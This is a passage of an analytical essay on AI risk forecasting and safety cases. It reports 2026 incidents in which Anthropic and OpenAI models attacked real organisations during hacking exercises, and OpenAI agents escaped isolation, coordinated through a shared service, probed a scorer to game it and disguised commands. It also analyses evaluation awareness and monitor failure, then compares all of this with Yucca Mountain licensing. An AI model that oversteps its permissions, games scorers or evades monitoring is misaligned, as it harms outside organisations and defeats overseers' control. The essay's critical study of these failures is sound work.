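METR had more inside information than the outside reviewers of DeepMind's case, but it still depended on what Anthropic chose to share. A reviewer who reads an unredacted report learns what the company claims, but not whether its records are accurate or complete. After the pilot, METR warned that its practices would not be robust to a developer that tried to game the review. It expected verification to become more important and wanted outsiders to make their own risk assessments as well as check the developer's. An outside assessment could start from different threats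 and might include one the company had left out.

### The breaches of July 2026

After OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking exercises and found three breaches of real organisations. It disclosed them on 30 July, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them. The breaches involved six runs, four of which hit the same organisation. That is about one run in 23,500, twice the rate obtained by counting incidents.

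In each exercise, the model was told to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. It was also told that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. The models had their usual safety training, but Anthropic had switched off the filters and monitoring that it adds to its released products.

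Three different models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

| Model | Reaction |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Suspected that it was on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation |
| An internal research model | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

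Anthropic noted that the newest model behaved best, which it said was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, but it warned against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents. The warning is justified, because if only one of three models stops, it will be the newest a third of the time by chance.

#### Operational failure or misalignment

Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. It saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. The models attacked because their instructions for the exercise were to attack, and they had reason to think everything they could reach was part of it. Cyber exercises often contain realistic details, so a realistic target does not by itself indicate that something is wrong.

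This explains how the attacks began better than why they continued. Anthropic writes that models that recognised a real system and kept going assumed it was part of the challenge. But it reports this reasoning in only two of Opus 4.7's four runs and gives no reason for the other two. The account also fits Mythos 5 imperfectly. Early in its run, that model reasoned that its planned action would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself on poor evidence that the internet was simulated. Anthropic conceded that, whatever the model believed, it went further than it ideally should have.

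A model's false belief that its target isn't real is also a weaker excuse for an attack, because Mythos 5 attacked no less often in AISI's exercise when it was told that its target was real.

#### What the breaches say about the predictions

The breaches are consistent with the prediction that a catastrophe is very unlikely. The most serious effect Anthropic found was the theft of credentials and access to several hundred rows of one organisation's data. The breaches support the prediction only weakly, because almost any incident short of a catastrophe would be consistent with it.

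The breaches also don't refute the claim about dangerous, coherent goals, because a model that attacks a stranger to finish an exercise need not have any long-term aim. But they show that a model can cause real harm without such an aim, and the sabotage reports contain little about that possibility. METR notes that the Opus 4.6 report did not set out to cover other harmful effects of AI. RobotCorp's unfinished case had a similar gap for mistakes by the agent.

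The incidents contradict Anthropic's belief that its test exercises were sealed off. Neither the company nor its partner noticed the open connection until Anthropic searched the records in July. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a follow-up letter that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either. An argument that relies on monitoring needs evidence that somebody is watching everywhere the models act, including the company's test environments.

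The safeguards on released products were off during these runs, so claims about those safeguards did not cover them. Anthropic says the safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. That is plausible, since the filters exist to stop misuse of this kind, but it is another prediction, and the disclosure describes no rerun with the filters on. The prediction also assumes that the safeguards are running. The Next Web reports that, according to the August Risk Report, 133 million exchanges with contractors ran without the bioweapon filters over eleven months. This lapse concerned a different danger, but it shows that a developer can be wrong about which safeguards are active.

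Anthropic said in July that it was discussing an independent review with METR, which would include access to every transcript and the ability to query the models. METR could then restart a model from the point where it recognised that its target was real, and measure how often it stopped. Anthropic was still planning the review at the end of August, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In its letter, Casar's office asks Anthropic to publish METR's findings in full.

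## How OpenAI's agents behaved in 2026 against what was predicted

In 2026 OpenAI published predictions of how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT, which it checked by measuring the rate after release. A "very low" rating for the risk of a catastrophe can't be checked against events unless the catastrophe happens. In July of that year, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, a setting that the ChatGPT predictions did not cover.

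### Forecasts from past conversations

OpenAI's system cards, which describe a new model and its test results, include a set of tests called Challenging Prompts, made up of real user messages that led earlier models to misbehave. These tests measure how a model handles hard cases, not how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, the share of unsafe replies to test prompts about non-violent wrongdoing fell from 7.7% to zero. In real use, the rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies.

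The comparison comes from Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They work at OpenAI and tested a different method:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
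4. Have a grading model count each known kind. Its share of the replies is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model.

OpenAI had begun using the method in its reviews before release by June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The researchers made forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. Six of them show the range of results, in cases per 100,000 replies:

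| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Fifteen of the 20 forecasts came within a factor of two of the observed rate, which is much closer than Anthropic's forecasts of rare outputs, though these behaviours are also more common. The other five were all too low. Multiplying every forecast by four would have put 19 of the 20 at or above the observed rate. The exception is calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was that this would nearly disappear, but its rate tripled.

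A forecast should also beat the lazy guess that the new model will behave like the old one. To compare the two, Williams and colleagues used a score based on how surprising the outcome was. If a forecast gives a rate p, and the behaviour then occurs in K of N replies, the penalty is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N.

The simulation had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average penalty was no better, mainly because its predictions for fabricated facts and calculator hacking were so far off. It had the lower penalty for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Forecasts are most useful for behaviours that change this much, but a developer doesn't know in advance which ones will.

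The timing also weakens the result a little, because the figures in the table come from a second round of forecasts. The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March, before the release, and they did not beat either the lazy guess or Challenging Prompts by a statistically significant margin. The team then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes.

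Most of the large errors came from the simulation rather than from changes in what users asked. The large errors remained when the team had GPT-5.4 reply again to real users' past conversations with it. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst error would have been about a factor of 2.5. If that estimate is right, better engineering could fix much of the problem.

Agreement between forecast and outcome is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same graders produce both numbers. If a grader misses half of the fabricated facts both before and after release, the forecast still looks accurate. Some graders also rely on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, so they would miss deception that the model did not write down.

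Like any test, a simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million. The main study also left out traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where a model may take hundreds of actions that depend on files and websites. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, the researchers avoided damage to live systems by having a second model simulate the result of each action. Given the original session and a copy of the code, the second model did this well enough that a judge model could identify the real session only slightly better than chance. This is promising, but ordinary coding sessions by employees are very different from a hacking exercise.

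Outside researchers can try the method with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. These logs worked fairly well, with an average error of a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. OpenAI had seen little reason to expect such old conversations to work.

### When a model recognises the test

Replies to real users' messages have another advantage, which is that the model has little reason to think it is in a test. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

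| Share of conversations in which | Real use | Simulation | Tests for scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, calls the conversation a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% |
| The model's reasoning mentions that somebody is evaluating it | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% |
| The model reasons about how others oversee or grade it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% |

The first row shows only that the clues are there, and the model under test may not have noticed them. The second misses any awareness that the model did not write down. The true figure for the scheming tests therefore probably lies between 27% and 100%. Even 27% is about 1,500 times the rate in real use.

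Training can also increase evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. A fall in bad behaviour during training can therefore be misleading, as METR warned.

Running more tests does not solve this. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, r₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and r₀ its rate in the others. The test then measures

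a·r₁ + (1 − a)·r₀,

while customers get something close to r₀. Suppose that the model misbehaves 1% of the time when it thinks the task is real and 0.01% of the time when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 99% of tests. The measured rate is about 0.02%, or one-fiftieth of the true one. With 10,000 runs, the 95% interval would be roughly 0.005% to 0.07%. With ten million runs it would shrink to 0.019% to 0.021%, which is a very precise measurement of the wrong thing.

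Evaluation awareness can make a model look less safe. In July, OpenAI's agents knew they were being tested, and many of them behaved worse because of it.

### What OpenAI assumed before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. It had switched off some safeguards, as capability testers usually do. Between 11 and 13 July, agents running on these models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

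OpenAI's plan for testing the models safely depended on four assumptions, which its technical report on the incident makes it possible to reconstruct:

| Assumption | What supported it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cannot reach the open internet | Network controls, and an internal service that supplied software packages | Agents got online in May and again in July |
| Agents work separately | A separate container for each run | About 1,200 agents exchanged messages through the shared service |
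| Agents try to solve the exercise they are given | The design of the exercises | Many agents looked for ways to cheat, especially on exercises they could not solve |
| Staff will notice trouble and stop it | Security monitoring and on-call responders | Staff saw warnings but let the tests continue or resume |

As support for the first two assumptions, OpenAI describes the design of the controls and its understanding of the threat at the time. Aviation regulators accept this kind of evidence for software, but only alongside disciplined checking and a rule that no single failure may be catastrophic. In OpenAI's case, one shared service could undermine both kinds of isolation.

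By July, OpenAI also had evidence against the assumptions. On 8 May an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to get internet access, and on 12 May another left a note for other agents. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the shared service, and around that time an internal team saw agents using the message board and going online without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the alert to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were online again the next day.

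Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. In safety-case terms, there was an outright defeater for the claim that the agents were isolated by the end of May. The leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp the significance of the messages between agents, so the people who could have withdrawn the claim didn't know it was false. After Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI first contacted the company as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack on 20 July.

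#### Impossible exercises and a shared message board

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible exercises, persistent models and messages between agents. But these conditions made one another more likely. A persistent agent with an impossible task explores its surroundings, which is how it finds other agents with the same problem. All three conditions had already appeared in May.

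Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any model. These 22% accounted for 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. This resembles the case of the invented coding agent, whose attacks came almost entirely from impossible tasks. ExploitGym had said that some exercises might be impossible, so a forecast based on the solvable ones would have left out the dangerous part of the test.

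Three researchers from the AI safety groups METR (two) and Redwood Research (one) spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some joined even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

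OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most a few per cent of them were attackers. That figure would be a poor basis for predicting the next test, because the agents recruited one another, which makes the 700 cases closer to one event than to 700 independent failures. There might have been no attack without the message board, or thousands of attackers with a busier one.

The two accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that the agents were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. But the agents wrongly believed that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the answers by legitimate hacking, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. If this is right, hiding the answers better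 would not have prevented the attack.

The agents also tried to disguise what they had done. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, an agent had made a command look like a different one, though only on a small scale. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed to falsify records of tool use had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs, but a developer who offers transcripts as evidence of good behaviour now has to show that the model could not have altered them.

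For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the full reasoning of OpenAI's agents, far more than most outside reviewers get. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and warned that these AI readers were often unreliable. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's earlier incidents or its planned fixes, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. A commenter on the forum copy thought these terms were too restrictive for OpenAI to take full credit for an independent investigation.

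Even specialists had not expected an attack like this. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators for Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot.

#### Would the missing safeguards have worked?

OpenAI argues that its commercial products are safer than the models in the test. In preliminary experiments after the breach, it gave the model the instructions and surrounding software that Codex customers get. The model's tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell to less than a hundredth of its former level. OpenAI also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, and that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

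OpenAI ran some tests, so this is better evidence than Anthropic gave for the similar claim that its filters would have blocked its own models' breaches. But OpenAI ran them after it knew what to look for, and an automatic reviewer that recognises a past attack may miss a new one. The claim about monitoring also assumes that people would have acted on the alert, but in June they received one, traced it to the right test and let the test continue.

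In June, the test kept running after an unexplained alarm. OpenAI has since changed its rules so that, after a severe alert, responders should pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This may be the most important of the changes, because it does not require anyone to predict what the agents will do next.

### Predictions that changed a decision

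OpenAI acted on weaker evidence in other cases. It let a few employees use a model built for long tasks, then paused their access when it saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it built new tests from those failures and added monitoring before it restored limited access. In August OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) while it studied how models behaved in smaller runs.

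In September OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI later gave Astra as an example of a model that it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI needed only to decide that it could not yet make the case for release, which it could do without knowing how often the model would have harmed customers.

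Decisions like this also distort the record of how well predictions perform. A developer that releases only the models it expects to behave well can check its favourable forecasts but not its unfavourable ones. Nobody will find out how GPT-6.1 Astra would have behaved with customers that autumn, and therefore whether the tests were too strict.

AISI's results for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, show how hard it is to predict behaviour in ordinary use from a test result. In simulated exercises before the release, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, more than four times the 6.3% rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. The strength of that comparison depends on the number of runs. Both percentages would fit 48 runs per model, for example, with attacks in 14 of Astra's runs and 3 of Sol's. The 95% intervals would then be about 18% to 43% for Astra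 and 2% to 17% for Sol, which do not overlap but leave the size of the increase very uncertain.

A customer's risk depends on two further numbers that the test does not supply. Suppose that one real task in 10,000 puts the model in a similar situation, and that the safeguards on the released product cut the rate by a factor of 100, as OpenAI's experiments suggested for a related behaviour. The rate in use would be

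0.0001 × 0.292 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0000003,

or about one task in 3.4 million. At ten million tasks a day, that is still about three attacks daily. If the safeguards failed, it would be nearly 300. The 29.2% is the only measured figure of the three for this model, and a developer could make the answer look acceptable or alarming by changing either of the others.

### Safety cases before training continues

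A safety case for release would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the main model involved was never a candidate for release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses definitions from Californian and EU law, applies to released models and only in some cases to models the company uses internally. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed earlier checks in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, and by November it had introduced safety cases into its process.

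OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to customers. Before a model moves to the next stage, safety reviewers assess whether all the protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and access. During research, when OpenAI knows least about a model's aims, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape or contact one another. These tests provide the evidence about whether isolation works that was missing in July, but only against models about as capable as the ones OpenAI already has.

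In a safety case for training, the developer has to predict how a model that does not exist yet will behave, using evidence from smaller models or earlier versions of the same one. This is risky because behaviour can change during training. According to OpenAI's review of the July incident, attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model, and serious forms of unauthorised communication rose sharply. Training had rewarded such behaviour when it led to a correct answer. Finding no such behaviour early in the run would therefore have been weak evidence of how the final model would behave, so a training case needs repeated checks and a rule for when to stop training.

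OpenAI also counts monitorability as evidence. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Training can reduce it if a grader sees the chain of thought and penalises bad intentions there, because the model may learn to stop writing them down. OpenAI discovered that graders had accidentally seen the chain of thought in some of its training, and it investigated whether the models had become harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. This exchange is a useful example for a training case to follow, because OpenAI published a possible defeater along with its evidence, and an outsider assessed both.

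The process OpenAI describes does not require such outside assessment. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of its own safety leaders, may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI calls the committee's oversight independent, but the committee is part of the organisation that wants to train the model. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to investigate serious incidents and establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would reliably address the causes. A training case that relies on those fixes needs evidence on both questions.

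OpenAI also wants its competitors to follow similar rules. In September it called for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. On 30 November it proposed that every developer show that its safeguards are sufficient before its models pass agreed levels of capability. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) adds that the first level would focus on whether the developer can reliably monitor the model.

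To define the levels, OpenAI suggests using perplexity together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

exp[−(log p₁ + … + log p_N)/N].

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A lower score means better prediction, so perplexity could be used to decide when a developer owes a new safety case, but it cannot show that the model is safe. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores are hard to compare between companies and do not capture improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. The internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol were similar in size, yet the research model did most of the damage in July, after training that emphasised persistence and teamwork.

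The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits. OpenAI has published perplexity scores for its own models, but these scores come from its internal code. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, notes that outsiders cannot verify them.

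## Licensing a nuclear waste site on a million-year forecast

For the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, American regulators had to decide how good a prediction must be when nobody can ever fully test it. The Department of Energy (DOE) planned to bury up to 70,000 metric tons of radioactive waste about 1,000 feet underground, according to *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 2004), a federal appeals court ruling on the rules for the site. Metal containers would hold the waste, shields would keep dripping water off them, and the rock would slow whatever leaked out. Some of the waste will stay radioactive for millions of years, far longer than the roughly 5,000 years of recorded history.

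The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits how much radiation from the site may reach people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether to license the repository, and DOE bears the burden of proof.

### What "reasonable expectation" means

DOE must show a "reasonable expectation" that the repository will stay within EPA's limits. Under the current rule, published in the eCFR's *Public Health and Environmental Standards for Disposal*, this means that the NRC is satisfied, on the full record, that the repository will comply. The definition has four further parts:

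- DOE owes less than absolute proof, because nobody can prove how a repository will perform over such a long time.
- The NRC must allow for the greater uncertainty of long-term projections.
- DOE may not leave out an important factor just because it is hard to quantify.
- DOE must analyse the full range of defensible values, not only the extremes.

NRC's matching licensing rule, *Reasonable expectation*, has nearly the same wording. Neither rule attaches a probability to "reasonable expectation", so EPA combined a numerical acceptance criterion with a standard of proof in words. Anthropic's risk reports express both the acceptance criterion and the standard of proof in words.

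Applying the third part would have revealed that RobotCorp's case set no number for harm through the firm's other systems. The fourth rules out deliberately pessimistic assumptions like those in the conservative Bayesian method for driverless cars, so DOE cannot rely on a worst-case calculation alone, even if the result is acceptable.

Nevada challenged the new phrase in court because it feared that the phrase was a weaker version of "reasonable assurance", the standard that the NRC applies to other nuclear facilities. The NRC replied that there was "no consequential difference" between the two, and its lawyer confirmed at the hearing that they were the same in substance. Nevada accepted this answer, so the judges never ruled on the point. But when the EPA revised its limits four years later, it suggested that the NRC need not apply the standard in exactly the same way to a million years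 as to much shorter periods, so the NRC could require less certainty about the distant future.

### From a list of hazards to a dose

DOE makes its forecast through a performance assessment, which has five main steps:

1. List the features, events and processes that might affect the repository. A fault in the rock is a feature, an earthquake is an event and corrosion is a process.
2. Exclude those that are too unlikely, which means an estimated chance below 1 in 100 million per year.
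3. Model how the rest would affect the containers, the flow of water and the spread of radioactive material. Run the models many times, with different plausible values for uncertain quantities such as the rate of corrosion.
4. For each run, calculate the yearly radiation dose to a hypothetical person living nearby.
5. Weight the results by the probability of each scenario, take the mean and compare it with the limit.

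The hypothetical person lives above the most contaminated groundwater outside the site's boundary, drinks two litres of well water a day, and otherwise lives like today's residents of nearby Amargosa Valley. DOE must vary the geology, water flow and climate over time but assume that society, technology and human biology stay as they were when it applied for the licence. The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government, had found that nobody can predict human activity more than a few hundred years ahead. The forecast therefore covers the repository's effects on people like those who live there now.

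The mean dose in year t is

D(t) = p₁D₁(t) + p₂D₂(t) + … + p_kD_k(t),

where each p is the probability of a scenario and each D is the average dose over the runs of that scenario. In an invented example with a limit of 100 millirem (a unit of radiation dose), the repository has a 99% chance of staying undisturbed and giving a dose of 1 millirem. It has a 1% chance of being hit by a volcano and giving 5,000. The mean is

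0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 5,000 ≈ 51 millirem,

which passes, although people living after the eruption would get 50 times the limit. If the volcano's probability were 2%, the mean would be about 101 millirem and the repository would fail. The median is 1 millirem in both cases, and so is the value that 95% of outcomes stay at or below. The mean therefore takes account of a tail risk that these other two measures miss, but it also lets a small chance of a very large dose pass.

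### Hazards too unlikely to count

The exclusion threshold keeps the analysis manageable, since DOE could otherwise add remote possibilities forever. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on performance assessments* (2010) sets it at 1 chance in 100 million per year. An earlier version of NRC's *Limits on performance assessments* expressed the same rate as 1 chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years.

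The same annual probability threshold excludes more risk when the forecast covers a longer period. A hazard just below the threshold has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in 10,000 years, but about a 1% chance in a million. If there are ten such hazards and they are independent, the chance that at least one occurs in a million years is nearly 10%. EPA's rule sets no limit on the combined probability of everything that DOE excludes. An applicant could also divide one hazard into several narrow ones, each below the threshold, so a reviewer has to check how the applicant drew up the list of hazards as well as their probabilities.

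DOE may also leave out a more likely hazard if it would make no significant difference to the results in the first 10,000 years. A slow process could be left out on these grounds and still matter much later. For the longer period, EPA's rule therefore requires DOE to consider earthquakes, volcanic activity, climate change and general corrosion. The rule also allows DOE to simplify, for example by assuming a constant climate after the first 10,000 years.

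Regulators took another approach to the danger that people might one day drill into the waste. DOE must assume that somebody looking for groundwater drills one hole straight through a decayed container and doesn't seal it properly, and must show that the resulting dose is within the limit. It doesn't have to estimate how likely this is, which avoids a forecast of human behaviour that nobody could defend. However, the test covers only the kind of accident that the regulators chose. The worst-case calculation for RobotCorp's coding agent avoided a forecast of scheming in the same way.

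### Why the 10,000-year limit fell

EPA's original 2001 rule limited the dose to 15 millirem a year for 10,000 years. DOE also had to calculate the highest dose after that and publish it in its environmental impact statement, but no limit applied to the result. The NRC wrote at the time that it did not have to make a finding about this later dose and that nobody could dispute it in the licensing hearing. It later conceded in court that opponents could dispute it in some circumstances.

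The choice of period mattered because, as the Academy had reported in 1995, the risk might not peak for tens or hundreds of thousands of years. The Academy thought scientists could assess most physical and geological aspects of the repository over about a million years, and it found no scientific basis for stopping at 10,000. It recommended judging the repository at the time of greatest risk, provided the geology was still stable enough to predict then.

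EPA replied that models could produce figures for the distant future, but those figures were not necessarily reliable enough for a licensing decision. It also pointed out that it used 10,000 years for other hazardous waste, and that many foreign programmes used the same period. It argued that a shorter period would focus attention on the repository's design, which people can control.

These are serious arguments, but the D.C. Circuit struck down the 10,000-year period because Congress had required EPA's standards to be "based upon and consistent with" the Academy's findings, and EPA had rejected the Academy's main recommendation outright. The judges said it might have been a very different case if EPA had started from the time of greatest risk and then adjusted for policy concerns. They did not decide whether 10,000 years would have been reasonable without that requirement.

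Nevada lost a related argument about how to test the repository's parts. The NRC's older rules set minimum standards for individual barriers. The rules for Yucca Mountain require several barriers and a description of what each can do, but set a numerical limit only for the whole system's performance. Nevada said this abandoned "defence in depth", the principle that one safeguard should still work if another fails. The court accepted the NRC's explanation that models of the whole system had improved and that estimates for a single barrier had many of the same uncertainties as estimates for the whole system.

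Testing only the whole system lets an engineer improve the part that matters most, but it makes the decision depend more on the overall model. If that model is wrong, a separate requirement for the containers might still protect people. An AI developer faces the same choice about whether its monitoring must meet its own standard or only contribute to a low total risk.

### A looser limit for the distant future

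EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) replaced the rejected part of the rule:

| Time after disposal | 2001 rule | 2008 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 years | 15 millirem a year | 15 millirem a year |
| 10,000 to 1 million years | Calculation required, but no limit | 100 millirem a year |

EPA first proposed 350 millirem for the later period, based on differences in natural background radiation between places. Many commenters objected to using natural radiation to justify exposure from an engineered site, and EPA found no agreed way to calculate indoor radon exposure in Amargosa Valley. It then chose 100 millirem, a limit that many countries use to protect the public. Outdoor background radiation in the valley is about 110 millirem a year. By EPA's nominal conversion, 100 millirem carries a yearly risk of fatal cancer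 of about 1 in 17,000, though EPA warned against treating this as a prediction of health effects so far ahead.

To justify having two limits, EPA measured how quickly the uncertainty grows. Its analysts used a simplified model of the site and assumed that just enough containers had failed to produce a mean dose of 15 millirem at 10,000 years. They then ran the model forward to the time of the highest dose, assuming no more containers failed. The spread between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the dose grew about 100-fold. The real uncertainty could be larger, because the timing of further container failures is also unknown.

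EPA concluded that a model this uncertain could not meaningfully distinguish small differences in dose hundreds of thousands of years from now, so a limit of 15 millirem would not necessarily protect people better than a higher one. That is a reason to think a very precise limit would be of little use, but not a reason to raise the limit. If the applicant bears the burden of proof, more uncertainty would normally make its task harder. EPA also judged that 100 millirem is acceptable for the public today and should therefore be acceptable for future generations. Someone who thinks later generations deserve the same protection as the people of the first 10,000 years could reasonably disagree. The Academy had called this a matter for social judgement.

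The licensing decision depends on more than the mean dose. Even if the mean was far below the limit, EPA expected the NRC to examine the data, models and assumptions, and to state clearly what it could and could not conclude from them.

### An application without a decision

DOE applied for permission to build the repository on 3 June 2008. The Obama administration then opposed the project and, as the Las Vegas Sun's *Nevada's nuclear dilemma* (2017) describes, deprived it of funding. DOE tried to withdraw the application in 2010, but an NRC licensing board refused to allow it. The NRC suspended the hearing in 2011, and in 2013 a court ordered the NRC to continue its review with the money it had left.

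NRC staff completed their safety evaluation in January 2015 and found that DOE's design met the requirements for the period after closure, including the dose limits up to a million years. They did not recommend permission to build, because DOE lacked some of the land and water rights it needed and the environmental review was incomplete. Nevada never got to challenge the staff's findings in a full hearing, and the commissioners never ruled on whether there was a reasonable expectation of compliance.

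The project stalled without anyone showing that the forecast was wrong. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that DOE cited no technical or safety problem when it moved to end the programme, according to OKDiario's *America built a nuclear tomb under the Nevada desert*. Pahrump Valley Times' *‘Yucca Mountain is dead’* reports that DOE has since made preliminary agreements with five other states that may host nuclear waste facilities. In Pahrump Valley Times' *Nevada senators want to ensure Yucca Mountain nuclear repository ‘remains dead’*, a DOE spokesperson says that Congress will probably have to change the law that makes Yucca Mountain the only candidate. A bill from Nevada's senators would formally revoke the licensing proceeding.

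### When a court accepted a forecast of zero

In *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court accepted a much simpler prediction about nuclear waste. When the NRC licensed a power plant, it had to consider the environmental effects of the plant's waste. It told its licensing boards to assume that a permanent repository, once sealed, would release no radioactivity, although no such repository existed.

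The D.C. Circuit, in an opinion by Judge Bazelon, rejected the rule because it kept the boards from considering the uncertainty about long-term storage. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It asked only whether the NRC's reasoning was arbitrary, and held that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the edge of scientific knowledge.

The justices did not find that the waste would never leak. They noted that the NRC was using the figure only to decide on individual power plants, not to approve a repository. The zero was also one entry in a larger table of estimates, and the NRC had been cautious in other entries.

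The NRC still had to consider the significant environmental effects and disclose them to the public. It had described how water might enter a repository after fault movement, a meteorite strike or human intrusion. It had also acknowledged that the evidence for safe storage was favourable but tentative, and concluded that these uncertainties were too small to change the decision on any one plant. The Court found this disclosure sufficient.

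A point forecast of zero can therefore be good enough for one decision and useless for another. When estimating next year's electricity use, an AI developer might assume that its model will never attack outsiders. The developer could not assume this when deciding whether to give the model internet access. DOE could not have assumed zero leakage at Yucca Mountain either, because leakage was what it had to assess.

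### Using the same rules for AI

The comparison with AI is weakest where the evidence comes from tests of behaviour. Metal has no equivalent of evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Scientists also understand corrosion and the movement of water through rock much better than developers understand why a model attacks a stranger's server. DOE has to extrapolate far beyond any experiment, but it can use physical laws to do so, whereas Anthropic's straight-line forecasts have no comparable theory behind them.

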